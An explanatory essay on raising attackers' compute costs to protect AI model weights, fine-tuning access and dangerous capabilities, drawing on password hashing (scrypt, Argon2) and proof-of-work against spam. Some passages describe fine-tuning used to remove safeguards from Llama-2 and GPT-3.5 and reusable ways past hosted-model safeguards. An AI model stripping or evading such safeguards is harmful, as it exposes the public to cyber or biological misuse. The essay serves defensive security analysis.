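# Raising attackers' compute costs to protect dangerous AI capabilities

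## What is being protected, and what a work factor is

Computer systems that store passwords usually make each password check slow on purpose. Someone who types the right password waits a fraction of a second and does not notice. A thief who has copied the file of stored password records must test guesses against it, often millions of them, and each guess takes the same fraction of a second. Memory-hard hashing, the best-developed form of the technique, makes each guess use a large amount of computer memory as well as time. Guessing is still possible, but it takes more time and hardware than most thieves can or will commit.

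Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar. Some models can, or may soon, give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and their developers want to keep that help from people who would misuse it. Deliberately requiring a lot of computation might stop these people, as a slow password check can stop a thief. Whether it does depends largely on what the attacker already has, and on whether they must do the computation on every attempt or only once.

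### What there is to protect

The most concrete asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and modify it. The research organisation RAND (2024) focused a study of AI security on weights because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. To use a stolen copy, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Unlike someone trying to crack a password, a thief who steals weights doesn't have to do the expensive computation, because the developer has already done it.

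*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point by comparing weights with research know-how. A thief can use a stolen weight file at once, but gets little from a stolen training method without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Fine-tuning access is a separate thing to protect. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small amount of data to change what it does. Companies use it to adapt a model to their documents or house style, but it can also undo safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. The risk therefore extends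 to any model that a provider lets customers fine-tune, even if the provider never releases the weights.

Weights and fine-tuning access matter for safety largely because they give people access to a dangerous capability, such as the ability to talk a novice through a step in making a pathogen. The capability is the hardest of the three to protect because it is neither a file nor a service. A developer can guard one model well and still fail to protect the capability if another model offers the same help with less protection.

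### Where the attacker stands

An attacker who can only query a hosted model is in the weakest position. Users reach such a model through its provider's servers, and the provider keeps the weights. Because every request goes through the provider, the provider can refuse it, delay it, charge for it or close the account.

An attacker who can fine-tune through a provider has more influence over the model but still has no copy of it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this attacker as someone who can only upload training data and observe the results. The provider can inspect the data before training on it. The altered model also stays on the provider's servers, so each later query still passes through them.

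An attacker who holds the weights has what the survey calls white-box access, and can read and change the numbers directly on hardware of their choosing. It makes no technical difference whether the attacker stole the weights or downloaded them from an open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, where providers can apply more control and monitoring. The report adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

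### Who the attackers are

Whether a step is expensive depends on the attacker's means. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes, which it called operational capacities, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. Each class has an approximate staff size, duration and budget for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
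| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
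| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

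The top class's budget is a million times the bottom one's. A step that cost $50,000 would exceed the budget of either of the first two classes but take only 0.5% of the budget of the fourth, OC4. Under RAND's definition, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND's classes are deliberately crude. They combine funding, skill, staffing, infrastructure and prior access into one scale, and RAND described them as thresholds along a continuum. Insiders fit this scale badly. A senior researcher stealing weights has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has access to the systems that matter. RAND put the two in the same class because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, even though the measures differ. Insiders are a difficult case for a strategy based on cost, because they already have what the expensive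 step would give an outsider.

RAND also designed the scale with theft in mind. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model through its ordinary interface may be quite different from a thief. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, assumes a novice attacker with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the dangerous field. The novice's budget falls between those of RAND's second and third classes. Their skills can't really be compared, because RAND's attackers know computer security and the novice lacks expertise in a field such as biology.

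### The work factor

The work factor principle is to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder borrowed this principle from people who analyse locks and safes. They discussed it separately from their main list of design principles, which security courses still teach.

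Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a password of four letters, which has 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possibilities with 26 choices for each letter. An attacker who must type each one at a terminal might well give up, since trying them all at an illustrative rate of one every five seconds would take 26 days of nonstop typing. They then supposed an attacker with a large computer that could try a million passwords per second, which would get through the list in under half a second. The time needed to try every possibility for the same password therefore depends on the attacker's position and equipment.

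If there are *N* equally likely passwords and each guess takes *c* units of computation, trying them all takes *N* × *c*, and an attacker will on average find the right one after about half of that. A defender can raise *N* by requiring longer passwords. With eight letters instead of four, a computer making a million guesses per second would need about 58 hours to try every password. The defender can also raise *c* by making each check slower, as some password systems do deliberately. If each check requires a thousand times more computation, so does the attacker's whole search, while an honest user needs only one check per login.

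Saltzer and Schroeder set the work factor principle apart from their main list because they thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. They explained that many protections leave an attacker nothing to try systematically. If a program refuses to open a file for the wrong user, guessing will not open it. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the program's code, and it is very difficult to estimate how long either will take.

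The calculation works best in cryptography. The US standards agency NIST defines *security strength* as a number tied to the amount of work, counted in operations, needed to break a system. Even there, the number depends on the best published attack. The record is more mixed in the rest of computer security. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 principles, found that most security analysts had come to accept the work factor and had learned to apply it to more kinds of weakness. Yet when Saltzer revisited the principles in a 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek, they left the work factor off the list. Smith also pointed out that work factors for different weaknesses "often defy direct comparison". For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a badly configured server both involve trial and error, but they take very different kinds of effort.

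The blog post *effective security* (2010) describes the difficulty of estimating an attacker's work in a way that is useful for AI. A defender often knows the most work an attack could take, because the attacker can always try every possibility, but never really knows the least, because nobody knows all the ways a protection can fail. A calculated work factor is therefore an upper bound on the attacker's work, though defenders easily mistake it for a lower bound.

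Most safeguards on AI models are the kind of protection whose work factor Saltzer and Schroeder thought could not be calculated. An attacker guessing a key of known length can expect to try about half the possible keys. Against a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker looks for some input that the training failed to cover, and no one can list the possible inputs to make the same calculation. Researchers can instead measure how long the search takes with known methods. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses the result in dollars, as the amount an attacker would expect to spend on attempts before finding a reusable way past a model's safeguards. A dollar figure allows comparison between models, which makes it more useful than calling one of them "robust". It is still an estimate for a particular kind of attacker using particular methods, and a better method could quickly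 lower it.

### What attackers pay with, and how often

Dollars are a convenient unit for measuring the resources an attack requires, but those resources are of several kinds. Password systems make attackers use processor time and memory for every guess. Attackers also spend money on fees, rented machines and purchased tools. Computation and money overlap because anyone can rent computers, but a fee goes to the provider, while forced computation is used up.

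Time differs from both. If a provider limits the number of requests per day, a rich attacker cannot directly pay to remove the delay, though opening more accounts may get around it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* measures effort mainly in time. It models how long a novice would be willing to keep trying, and how many harmful requests an attacker gets answered per unit of time spent evading the safeguards. Delay also gives the defender longer to notice the attack.

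The remaining resource that a defender can make attackers risk is identity. A provider may demand a verified name, an institution or a payment record before it grants access, and an attacker who gets caught loses that identity and perhaps more. This loss matters more to some attackers than to others. *Cost of Attack*, a set of undated notes on the USENIX website, lists indifference to detection among an attacker's resources, along with others such as the time available before the defender takes corrective action. The notes also state that having plenty of one resource reduces the need for the others. An attacker with many stolen identities needs less patience, and one with inside knowledge needs less computation. If a defender increases the amount needed of only one resource, attackers may therefore substitute another.

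How often the attacker pays matters at least as much as the price. Let *F* be the cost of finding a way through a protection, and *c* the cost of each use afterwards. Then *n* uses cost *F* + *n* × *c* in total, or *F*/*n* + *c* each. Suppose a way past some safeguard costs $20,000 to find and ten cents to use. If it is used only once, that use costs $20,000.10. If ten thousand people split the cost of finding it and each use it once, each pays $2.10. Security engineers use the term "class break" for an attack that is expensive to find but almost free to repeat or share. A well-built password file leaves no *F* to spread across passwords, because a thief who cracks one must pay the full cost again to crack the next.

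RAND's 2024 study warned about the same effect in conventional hacking. Analysts often estimate the cost of an attack from the cost of its components. For example, they might estimate that a serious flaw in Chrome costs $500,000 to buy or develop. But for a state that already has a stock of such flaws and reuses them, one more attack costs much less. A defender who compared $500,000 with the value of the target would overestimate the protection.

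The provider of a hosted model can charge for every query and raise the price when attacks increase. However, an attacker's search may produce a reusable method that works on most harmful requests. In that case, the price per query protects the model only during the search. Afterward, it is a small fee on each misuse until the provider finds and closes the gap. Fine-tuning through a provider works similarly, except that the attacker pays for the training job first and then for each query to the altered model.

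Once an attacker holds the weights, no one can charge them for using the model. They still pay for electricity and chips, but at market prices the developer doesn't control. Any further obstacle has to be in the weights already, and one person who overcomes it can share the altered copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that published weights can circulate freely and indefinitely. The developer cannot make copies already in circulation harder to modify.

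## How memory-hard hashing works and what it depends on

### Guessing passwords from a stolen file

When someone registers on a well-run server, the server generates a random string, called the salt, and feeds the password and the salt into a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of bits that nobody knows how to convert back. The server stores the username, the salt and the resulting hash, but not the password. At each login, it repeats the calculation with the typed password and the stored salt and checks whether the hashes match.

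A server can lock an account after several wrong guesses at the login page, but a thief with a copy of the password file can keep guessing. In this offline attack, the thief hashes each likely password with the salt from a record and compares the result with the stored hash. Free programs automate the process. They combine dictionary words with brute force, and graphics processors later made them faster, according to a retrospective on password hashing from the computing association USENIX.

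Because each record has a different salt, the thief must attack each password individually, as Bai, Blocki and Ameri explain in *Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (2024). Without salts, users with the same password would have the same hash, and the thief could check one guess against the whole file by computing a single hash.

Key stretching makes each of those guesses slower by repeating the computation. If a password has *t* bits of strength, meaning it is one of 2<sup>*t*</sup> equally likely possibilities, trying them all takes 2<sup>*t*</sup> hashes. If the server's function needs 2<sup>*s*</sup> operations per guess, the search takes 2<sup>*s*+*t*</sup> operations. Eight random lower-case letters have about 37.6 bits, and repeating the hash a million times adds about 20 more. The thief then needs roughly 2<sup>57.6</sup> operations, while the user waits for a million, or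 about a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor.

The idea dates from the late 1970s, when the Unix operating system ran passwords through a cipher 25 times. PBKDF2 and bcrypt, two later functions that are still common, let the administrator choose the number of repetitions.

### Why repetition alone loses ground

An administrator who can choose the number of repetitions can raise it as computers get faster. This keeps pace with attackers only if they use the same kind of computer as the server, and in 2009 Percival pointed out in *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* that they can use other hardware. Because a password search splits into independent guesses, an attacker gains nothing from finishing any one guess sooner. The attack's efficiency depends on how many guesses a given amount of hardware can make in a given time. Percival measured the attack's cost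 in dollar-seconds, the price of the hardware multiplied by how long the attacker needs it.

A hash circuit takes up very little of a chip, so a custom chip can run a great many of them in parallel. As components shrink, more circuits fit into the same area. The cost of a search therefore falls every year, even if the administrator keeps raising the number of repetitions to hold login time constant.

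Bitcoin mining shows how large the gap between specialized chips and ordinary processors has become, because miners compute the hash function SHA-256 on chips built for nothing else. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, mention a $3,000 mining machine that computes 14 trillion SHA-256 hashes per second. They put an ordinary processor at about 10 million, so the machine is 1.4 million times faster. Using mining rewards from 2013, they priced one hash at about $7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. Tippe and Berner (2025), in *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software*, did a similar calculation with figures from February 2025 and got about $7 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, a roughly 10,000-fold drop in about twelve years. To offset that drop with repetition alone, a server would have had to double its repetitions 13 times.

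Memory-hard hashing requires a large block of memory for each guess. Every copy of the hashing circuit therefore needs its own block, so far fewer copies fit on a chip. This adds little expense for the honest user, because an ordinary computer already has plenty of memory. Percival argued that, of a general-purpose computer's useful resources, memory is the most expensive to reproduce in custom hardware.

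### Memory-hard functions and ROMix

Percival called an algorithm *memory-hard* if the memory it uses grows almost as fast as its number of operations. An algorithm that takes *T*(*n*) operations and uses *S*(*n*) memory locations on an input of size *n* is memory-hard if *S*(*n*) ∈ Ω(*T*(*n*)<sup>1−ε</sup>). Here Ω means "grows at least as fast as", and the small ε allows for minor factors that depend on the model of the computer.

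Using a lot of memory is not enough by itself. HEKS, a design from 1999, could fill as much memory as the user had to spare, but Percival showed that many processors sharing that memory could finish its calculation far sooner than one processor could. An attacker would pay for the memory but occupy it only briefly. Percival therefore defined a stricter property. A function is *sequential memory-hard* if

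- a memory-hard algorithm can compute it on an ordinary machine in *T*(*n*) operations, and
- no parallel machine with *S*\*(*n*) processors and *S*\*(*n*) memory can compute it in an expected time *T*\*(*n*) such that *S*\* × *T*\* = O(*T*(*n*)<sup>2−*x*</sup>), for any *x* > 0.

The second requirement means that an attacker's memory multiplied by their running time must grow essentially as the square of the honest user's running time, no matter how many processors the attacker has.

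ROMix, the core of Percival's password function scrypt, meets this definition. It takes a starting block of data, which scrypt derives from the password and salt, and a number *N* that sets how much memory and computation it uses.

1. Store the starting block as *V*<sub>0</sub>. Hash it and store the result as *V*<sub>1</sub>, hash that and store it as *V*<sub>2</sub>, and continue until there are *N* stored blocks. Hash the last one to get a working block *X*.
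2. Read *X* as a number and take its remainder after division by *N*. Call the remainder *j*.
3. Combine *X* with the stored block *V*<sub>*j*</sub>, bit by bit, and hash the combination. The result is the new *X*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run *N* times. The final *X* is the output.

The index of the stored block that step 3 needs comes from the previous hash and is effectively random. Nobody can predict it before that hash is finished, so extra processors can't work ahead on later rounds.

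An attacker might try to save memory by keeping only some of the blocks and recomputing the others when needed. Suppose they keep *p* of the *N* blocks, evenly spaced. Each lookup then takes about *N*/(2*p*) hashes on average, starting from a block they kept. Multiplying this time by the *p* blocks of memory gives about *N*/2 per lookup, whatever *p* is, or about *N*<sup>2</sup>/2 over *N* lookups. Halving the memory therefore doubles the time without reducing memory multiplied by time.

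The main advantage of memory-hard hashing over plain repetition is that the attacker's cost grows with *N*<sup>2</sup>. Doubling *N* doubles the user's wait, but an attacker needs twice as much memory for twice as long, so each guess costs about four times as much. Doubling the repetitions in PBKDF2 or bcrypt only doubles the attacker's cost.

### Percival's estimates and the proof for scrypt

Percival estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on custom chips to find one password in a year on average. Faster hash settings suit a login page, and slower ones suit file encryption, where users will wait several seconds.

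| Function and user's wait | 8 random lower-case letters | 8 random printable characters |
|---|---|---|
| PBKDF2, 0.1 seconds | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| bcrypt, 0.095 seconds | $4 | $130,000 |
| scrypt, 0.064 seconds | $150 | $4.8 million |
| PBKDF2, 5 seconds | $29 | $920,000 |
| bcrypt, 3 seconds | $130 | $4.3 million |
| scrypt, 3.8 seconds | $610,000 | $19 billion |

The right-hand column shows that the cost of an attack grows about linearly with the number of repetitions for bcrypt and quadratically with *N* for scrypt. The slower bcrypt setting uses 32 times as many repetitions as the faster one and costs about 33 times as much to attack. The slower scrypt setting has an *N* 64 times larger and costs about 4,000 times as much to attack, close to 64<sup>2</sup> = 4,096.

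The dollar figures are rough estimates that assume chip technology from about 2002 and count only the hashing circuits. Percival warned that boards, power and cooling could make the true cost ten times higher, and that better chips and better circuit designs could each make it ten times lower. The comparison between functions is more reliable because most of these errors affect all the functions.

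Percival also gave a proof that ROMix is sequential memory-hard. In 2017, *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard*, by Alwen, Chen and colleagues, reported that this analysis was incorrect and proved a stronger result, using a different measure of memory use. Percival had multiplied the running time by the peak memory, but a calculation might need its peak for only a moment. An attacker could then run many guesses on shared memory, timed so that their peaks fell at different moments. The 2017 paper instead added up the memory in use at every step, a total that such scheduling can't reduce.

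The result was hard to prove because an attacker need not store whole blocks. They might store some combination of them, or discard blocks they expect not to need. The proof covers all such strategies. For *n* stored blocks of *w* bits each, it shows that the total is almost certainly greater than *n*<sup>2</sup>(*w* − 4 log *n*)/25. The ordinary way of computing ROMix has a total proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>*w*, so an attacker can improve on it by at most a constant factor, though the proof allows that this factor could be a few dozen. The proof also treats the underlying hash as a perfectly random function, a standard idealisation that no real hash function strictly satisfies.

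### Argon2 and its settings

The usual recommendation today is Argon2, which won an open competition for password hashing functions in 2015. *RFC 9106*, by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, specifies it. Argon2 fills memory with blocks of 1,024 bytes, computing each new block from the one before it and another block in memory. It can make further passes over the same memory, mixing new results into the old ones. The administrator sets the amount of memory, the number of passes and the number of lanes, which are chains of blocks that several processor cores can fill at the same time.

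Argon2's variants differ in how they pick the other block. Argon2d uses the data computed so far, as ROMix does, so the order in which it reads memory depends on the password. Someone running a program on the same machine might learn something about the password by timing those reads. Argon2i avoids this leak by reading memory in an order that does not depend on the password. But an attacker who knows the order beforehand can plan which blocks to keep, and Alwen and colleagues note that no function of this kind can reach the full *n*<sup>2</sup>*w* cost. Argon2id, the main variant, reads in a password-independent order for the first half of the first pass and in a data-dependent order after that.

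For general use, Biryukov and colleagues recommend Argon2id with 2 GiB of memory, one pass and four lanes. When memory is limited, they suggest 64 MiB, three passes and four lanes. The web-security organisation OWASP sets a much lower minimum of 19 MiB, two passes and one lane, according to a lesson from the programming school Boot.dev. According to the same lesson, a burst of login attempts can overload the server if the setting is too demanding.

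Developers often choose weaker settings than these. Tippe and Berner examined the Argon2 settings in 161 public software projects and rated 46.6% weaker than OWASP's recommendations. The share was 60% among projects created up to 2018 and 33% among those created from 2022 to 2024. Password managers and file-encryption tools, which have the most to protect, did no better than other applications, though the sample included only 15 of them.

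### When a thief stops guessing

How much each guess must cost to deter an attacker depends on what a cracked password is worth. Blocki and colleagues modelled a profit-seeking thief who knows which passwords are popular and tries the most popular first. The average value of the next guess is the value of a cracked password multiplied by the chance that the guess is right, given that all the earlier ones failed. The thief gives up once that falls below the cost of a guess. If a password sells for $4 and the next guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the thief will pay up to $0.000004 to make it.

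To find *q*, the researchers needed to know how people choose passwords, so they used frequency data that Yahoo! had released on 70 million passwords, with noise added to protect users. The data closely fitted a version of Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In the fitted model, the *t* most popular passwords cover a fraction 0.0211 × *t*<sup>0.2166</sup> of users. Guessing the million most popular passwords would therefore crack about 42% of accounts.

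The chance that a guess succeeds falls at first as the thief moves on to rarer passwords. On this fit, it reaches a minimum of about one in 22.5 million after the thief has cracked some 78% of accounts, then rises because fewer possibilities remain. A thief willing to pay for 22.5 million guesses to get one password therefore never has a reason to stop, so the protection fails all at once when *v*/*k* rises past about 22.5 million.

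Blocki and colleagues applied the model to breaches at Yahoo!, Dropbox, the dating site Ashley Madison and the password manager LastPass, all of which had used key stretching without memory-hardness. LastPass had the highest known repetition count, 100,000 of PBKDF2, which was ten times the minimum that NIST set in 2017. At 2013 hash prices, each guess at a LastPass password cost about $7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The lowest value the researchers considered for a password was 28 cents, which allowed for prices falling as stolen passwords flooded the market and would still pay for 400 million guesses. Across ten password collections, the highest threshold they calculated for a rational thief to crack every password that followed Zipf's law was about 92 million guesses. They therefore concluded that such a thief would crack all of those passwords, which probably means most passwords.

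These are a model's predictions, not counts of passwords that thieves cracked. The model probably also overstates the risk to sites that used bcrypt, because it sets the cost of one bcrypt repetition equal to that of one SHA-256 hash. Percival's estimates imply that a bcrypt repetition costs an attacker about 300 times as much as a PBKDF2 repetition. With that correction, Dropbox's 256 repetitions would still fall well short of the threshold for a 28-cent password, but Ashley Madison's 4,096 would be near it. The finding on LastPass doesn't depend on bcrypt.

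Memory-hard functions protect passwords much better in the same model. Blocki and colleagues assumed that a memory-hard function with τ steps costs the attacker τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/3000, where one unit is the price of a hash. At about a million steps, which take a tenth of a second, a guess costs some 350 times as much as with plain repetition. They predicted that a memory-hard function could keep a thief who values each password at $4 from cracking more than 20% of passwords, without an unacceptable login delay. With PBKDF2 or bcrypt, users would have to wait more than 400 seconds for the same protection.

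### Weak passwords and random keys

Tippe and Berner tested how much Argon2 helps when an attacker has a fixed budget of $0.10, $1 or $20 for each account. They started with 16.4 million passwords of at least eight characters from RockYou, a site whose passwords leaked in 2009. Half of these had less than 21.7 bits of strength. Tippe and Berner then made an artificial set by doubling each password's strength in bits, to represent users who choose more carefully.

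| Passwords and budget per account | SHA-256 | Argon2, 46 MiB | Argon2, 2 GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou, $1 | 99.83% cracked | 98.81% | 96.89% |
| Doubled strength, $1 | 88.31% | 50.74% | 38.92% |
| Doubled strength, $20 | 91.85% | 59.16% | 48.69% |

Argon2 hardly helped the RockYou users. When the site used SHA-256, an attacker spending $0.10 per account could crack 99.77% of their passwords, and spending $1 cracked few more. The researchers estimated that each Argon2 guess with 2 GiB of memory costs $2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. A password with 21.7 bits takes about 3.4 million guesses, so cracking it costs around a thousandth of a cent. Among the stronger passwords, Argon2 with 46 MiB protected more than a third of all accounts against an attacker spending $1 per account. Raising the memory to 2 GiB, about 44 times as much, protected only another 12%.

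The estimated price per guess favours the attacker. Tippe and Berner derived it from what people earn mining the cryptocurrency Monero, which uses a related function, then divided by 100 to allow for Monero's extra work. When they instead calculated it from the electricity ordinary processors would use, the price was about 150,000 times higher. Even at that price, a typical RockYou password would cost only about $1.40 to crack.

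Unlike passwords, the 2<sup>128</sup> possible values of a random 128-bit cryptographic key are all equally likely, so an attacker can't speed up the search by trying common ones first. Searching half of them at the 2025 price of a SHA-256 hash would cost about $10<sup>20</sup>, roughly a million times the world's yearly economic output, so such a key needs no stretching. Stretching could not make a typical RockYou password as strong, because the server would have to make up the missing 106 bits by doing 2<sup>106</sup> operations at every login.

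Stretching therefore matters for secrets that are hard to guess but not hard enough, usually ones that people have to remember. Someone who encrypts a file such as model weights with a random key gains nothing by slowing down each guess, and instead has to keep the key from being stolen.

### Five conditions for imposed costs to protect

None of these papers gives general conditions under which forcing an attacker to compute protects something. The password case suggests five: repetition, no shortcut, no other route, adjustability and bounded reward. A scheme that uses the same strategy for AI models would need an equivalent of each.

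*Repetition* means that the attacker must run the computation many times and the defender only once, as a thief and a server do with salted passwords. The whole benefit comes from this ratio. If a thief needed only one computation to get in, the server couldn't make them wait any longer than its own users. Bai and colleagues increased the ratio by making wrong guesses take more computation to check than right ones. When a user registers, their server picks one of several running times for the hash function at random and doesn't store which it picked. At login it tries the shortest first. A correct password often matches early, but ruling out a wrong one requires running the function for the longest time. In their tests, this reduced the share of passwords that a rational attacker would crack by up to 10%.

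There must also be *no shortcut*, meaning no cheaper way to do the same computation. HEKS failed because it had one, and plain repetition partly fails because custom chips do the same work for less money. The proof for scrypt rules out large savings of this kind only if scrypt's underlying hash function has no weaknesses. Cryptographers trust hash functions and ciphers largely because years of attempts to break them have failed, and researchers now use AI systems in those attempts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

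A more serious announcement followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Two days earlier, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms in current use was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so their announcement doesn't show whether scrypt, Argon2 or the hash functions inside them are affected. They did note that the weaknesses had always existed, which means the affected systems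 had been easier to attack than their users believed, possibly for decades.

Even a perfect hash function helps only if attackers have *no other route* to what it protects. Ashley Madison hashed its passwords with bcrypt, but a programming error left some of them protected only by MD5, a fast and outdated hash. According to Blocki and colleagues, a group of password crackers noticed the error and recovered about 11 million passwords in ten days. Other routes are outside the server's control. A user may type the password into a fake login page or reuse it on a site with weaker protection. Attackers routinely try passwords recovered from one site on others, according to USENIX.

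Because hardware keeps getting cheaper, a defender needs *adjustability*, the ability to make the hash harder to compute later. To set up Argon2, Biryukov and colleagues recommend deciding how much memory and time each login can use, then running as many passes as fit within those limits. An administrator can repeat this every few years and convert each record when its owner next logs in. But a stolen copy keeps the settings it had on the day of the theft, and the thief can wait for cheaper chips. Thieves took 500 million password records from Yahoo! in 2014, and the public did not learn of it until 2016, so most users had no reason to change their passwords in the meantime.

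*Bounded reward* means that the prize is worth only a limited amount to the attacker. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the thief gives up only because a password is worth a limited sum, which they put at no more than $30. If one account is worth a thousand times as much as another, each guess must cost a thousand times as much to protect the more valuable account equally well. With plain repetition, the login would take a thousand times as long. The cost of a memory-hard function grows with the square of the delay, so the login would take only about 32 times as long, but that would still turn half a second into 16 seconds. Blocki and colleagues modeled thieves who want to sell passwords in bulk, and expressly excluded a government that wants one particular person's password. They thought that even a government would weigh the cost of cracking a password against the intelligence it might yield,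 but a government may be willing to pay far more than any black-market price.

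## Charging computation for each query to a hosted model

A password thief has to compute a hash for every guess. The provider of a hosted model can require similar work from its users, because every query passes through its servers. It can withhold each answer until the user's computer has solved a puzzle that takes much more computation to solve than to check. Computer scientists call this proof of work and first proposed it as a defense against junk email. Its failure there shows the obstacles it would face with AI models.

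### Puzzles against junk email

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so anyone can send millions. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making the sender's computer do some work for each message. They chose computation over a fee because they thought a note between friends should not cost as much as a stamp. Under their scheme, the sender computes a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's mail program discards any message without the right result.

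A pricing function must take a moderate amount of time to compute, perhaps ten seconds, and much less to check. Computing it for a thousand messages must also take about a thousand times as much work as for one, so that bulk senders gain no advantage. Dwork and Naor's simplest example was finding a square root modulo a large prime *p*. Given *x*, the sender must find a *y* whose square leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by *p*. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, while every known way of finding it takes at least about log *p* multiplications, or roughly a thousand for the 1,024-bit primes they suggested. Some of their other functions had a secret shortcut, which a trusted agent could use to send legitimate bulk mail for a fee.

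Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 without knowing of this work, uses a simpler puzzle. The sender tries one number after another until the hash of the recipient's address and that number begins with enough zeros (Back, 2002, *Hashcash*). The recipient checks the result with a single hash and keeps a list of used solutions so that nobody can reuse one. In an interactive version, the server issues the puzzle and can make it harder when traffic is heavy. A model provider would need this version because it lets the provider set a different difficulty for each user.

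### Why the price hurt honest senders too

It is hard to choose how much computation to require. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* how long an email puzzle would have to take to limit spam. They estimated that a spammer needed about $2 a day from each computer to cover costs and make a living. Spammers had at times charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that rate they could stay in business by sending 2,000 a day from each machine. Limiting them to that number would require a puzzle that takes 43 seconds.

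An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, leaving a 33-fold gap between honest use and the limit. But spammers would buy fast machines, while honest senders would use whatever they already had. Researchers had designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does, but the fastest machines could still solve these about four times as quickly as the slowest. This difference in speed reduced the gap to about eightfold.

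Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines. Keeping spam to 1% of email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. That limit was only about four times average honest use.

Many honest senders send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton checked a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the daily limits would stop between 0.6% and 1.6% of them. Many people turn on their computers shortly before sending their email, so they can't spread the work over 24 hours as a spammer can. When the researchers looked at hourly sending, the share affected rose to between 5% and 13%. They thought a workable scheme would need honest and abusive use to differ by many orders of magnitude. Password hashing meets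 this condition, since a thief makes millions of guesses for each login by the real user.

The replies mostly proposed requiring more computation from some senders than from others. Adam Back suggested a puzzle only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that such additions might change the calculation but would complicate the system, and that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". In the same debate, Back explained that his own mail system did not require puzzles, but used them to avoid filtering out legitimate mail by mistake.

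*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed setting the difficulty of each email sender's puzzles by the sender's reputation. In the fuller version in Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, a new sender starts with hard puzzles, moves to easy ones after sending several legitimate messages, and returns to hard ones if a filter detects spam. Liu cited a security company's finding that 30% of email came from internet addresses the company had not seen before, and that more than 95% of this email was malicious. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* similarly proposed using existing spam filters to decide which senders should have to do the computation.

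These schemes could avoid most of the harm to honest senders, but only if a filter can already tell honest senders from spammers. A filter that can do that can simply block the spam, so the puzzle is useful mainly where the filter is unsure. Dwork, who co-invented the idea, agreed that hijacked machines had made it unusable, according to a post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. Years later, Clayton summed up the problem in a mailing-list thread called *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*: "Basically the bad guys have more computers than the good guys".

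### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Website owners revived Hashcash's approach in 2025 to try to keep out crawlers that copy pages to train AI models. Many installed Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser find a number whose hash begins with 16 zero bits. This takes about 65,000 tries, and the visitor can then use the site for a week.

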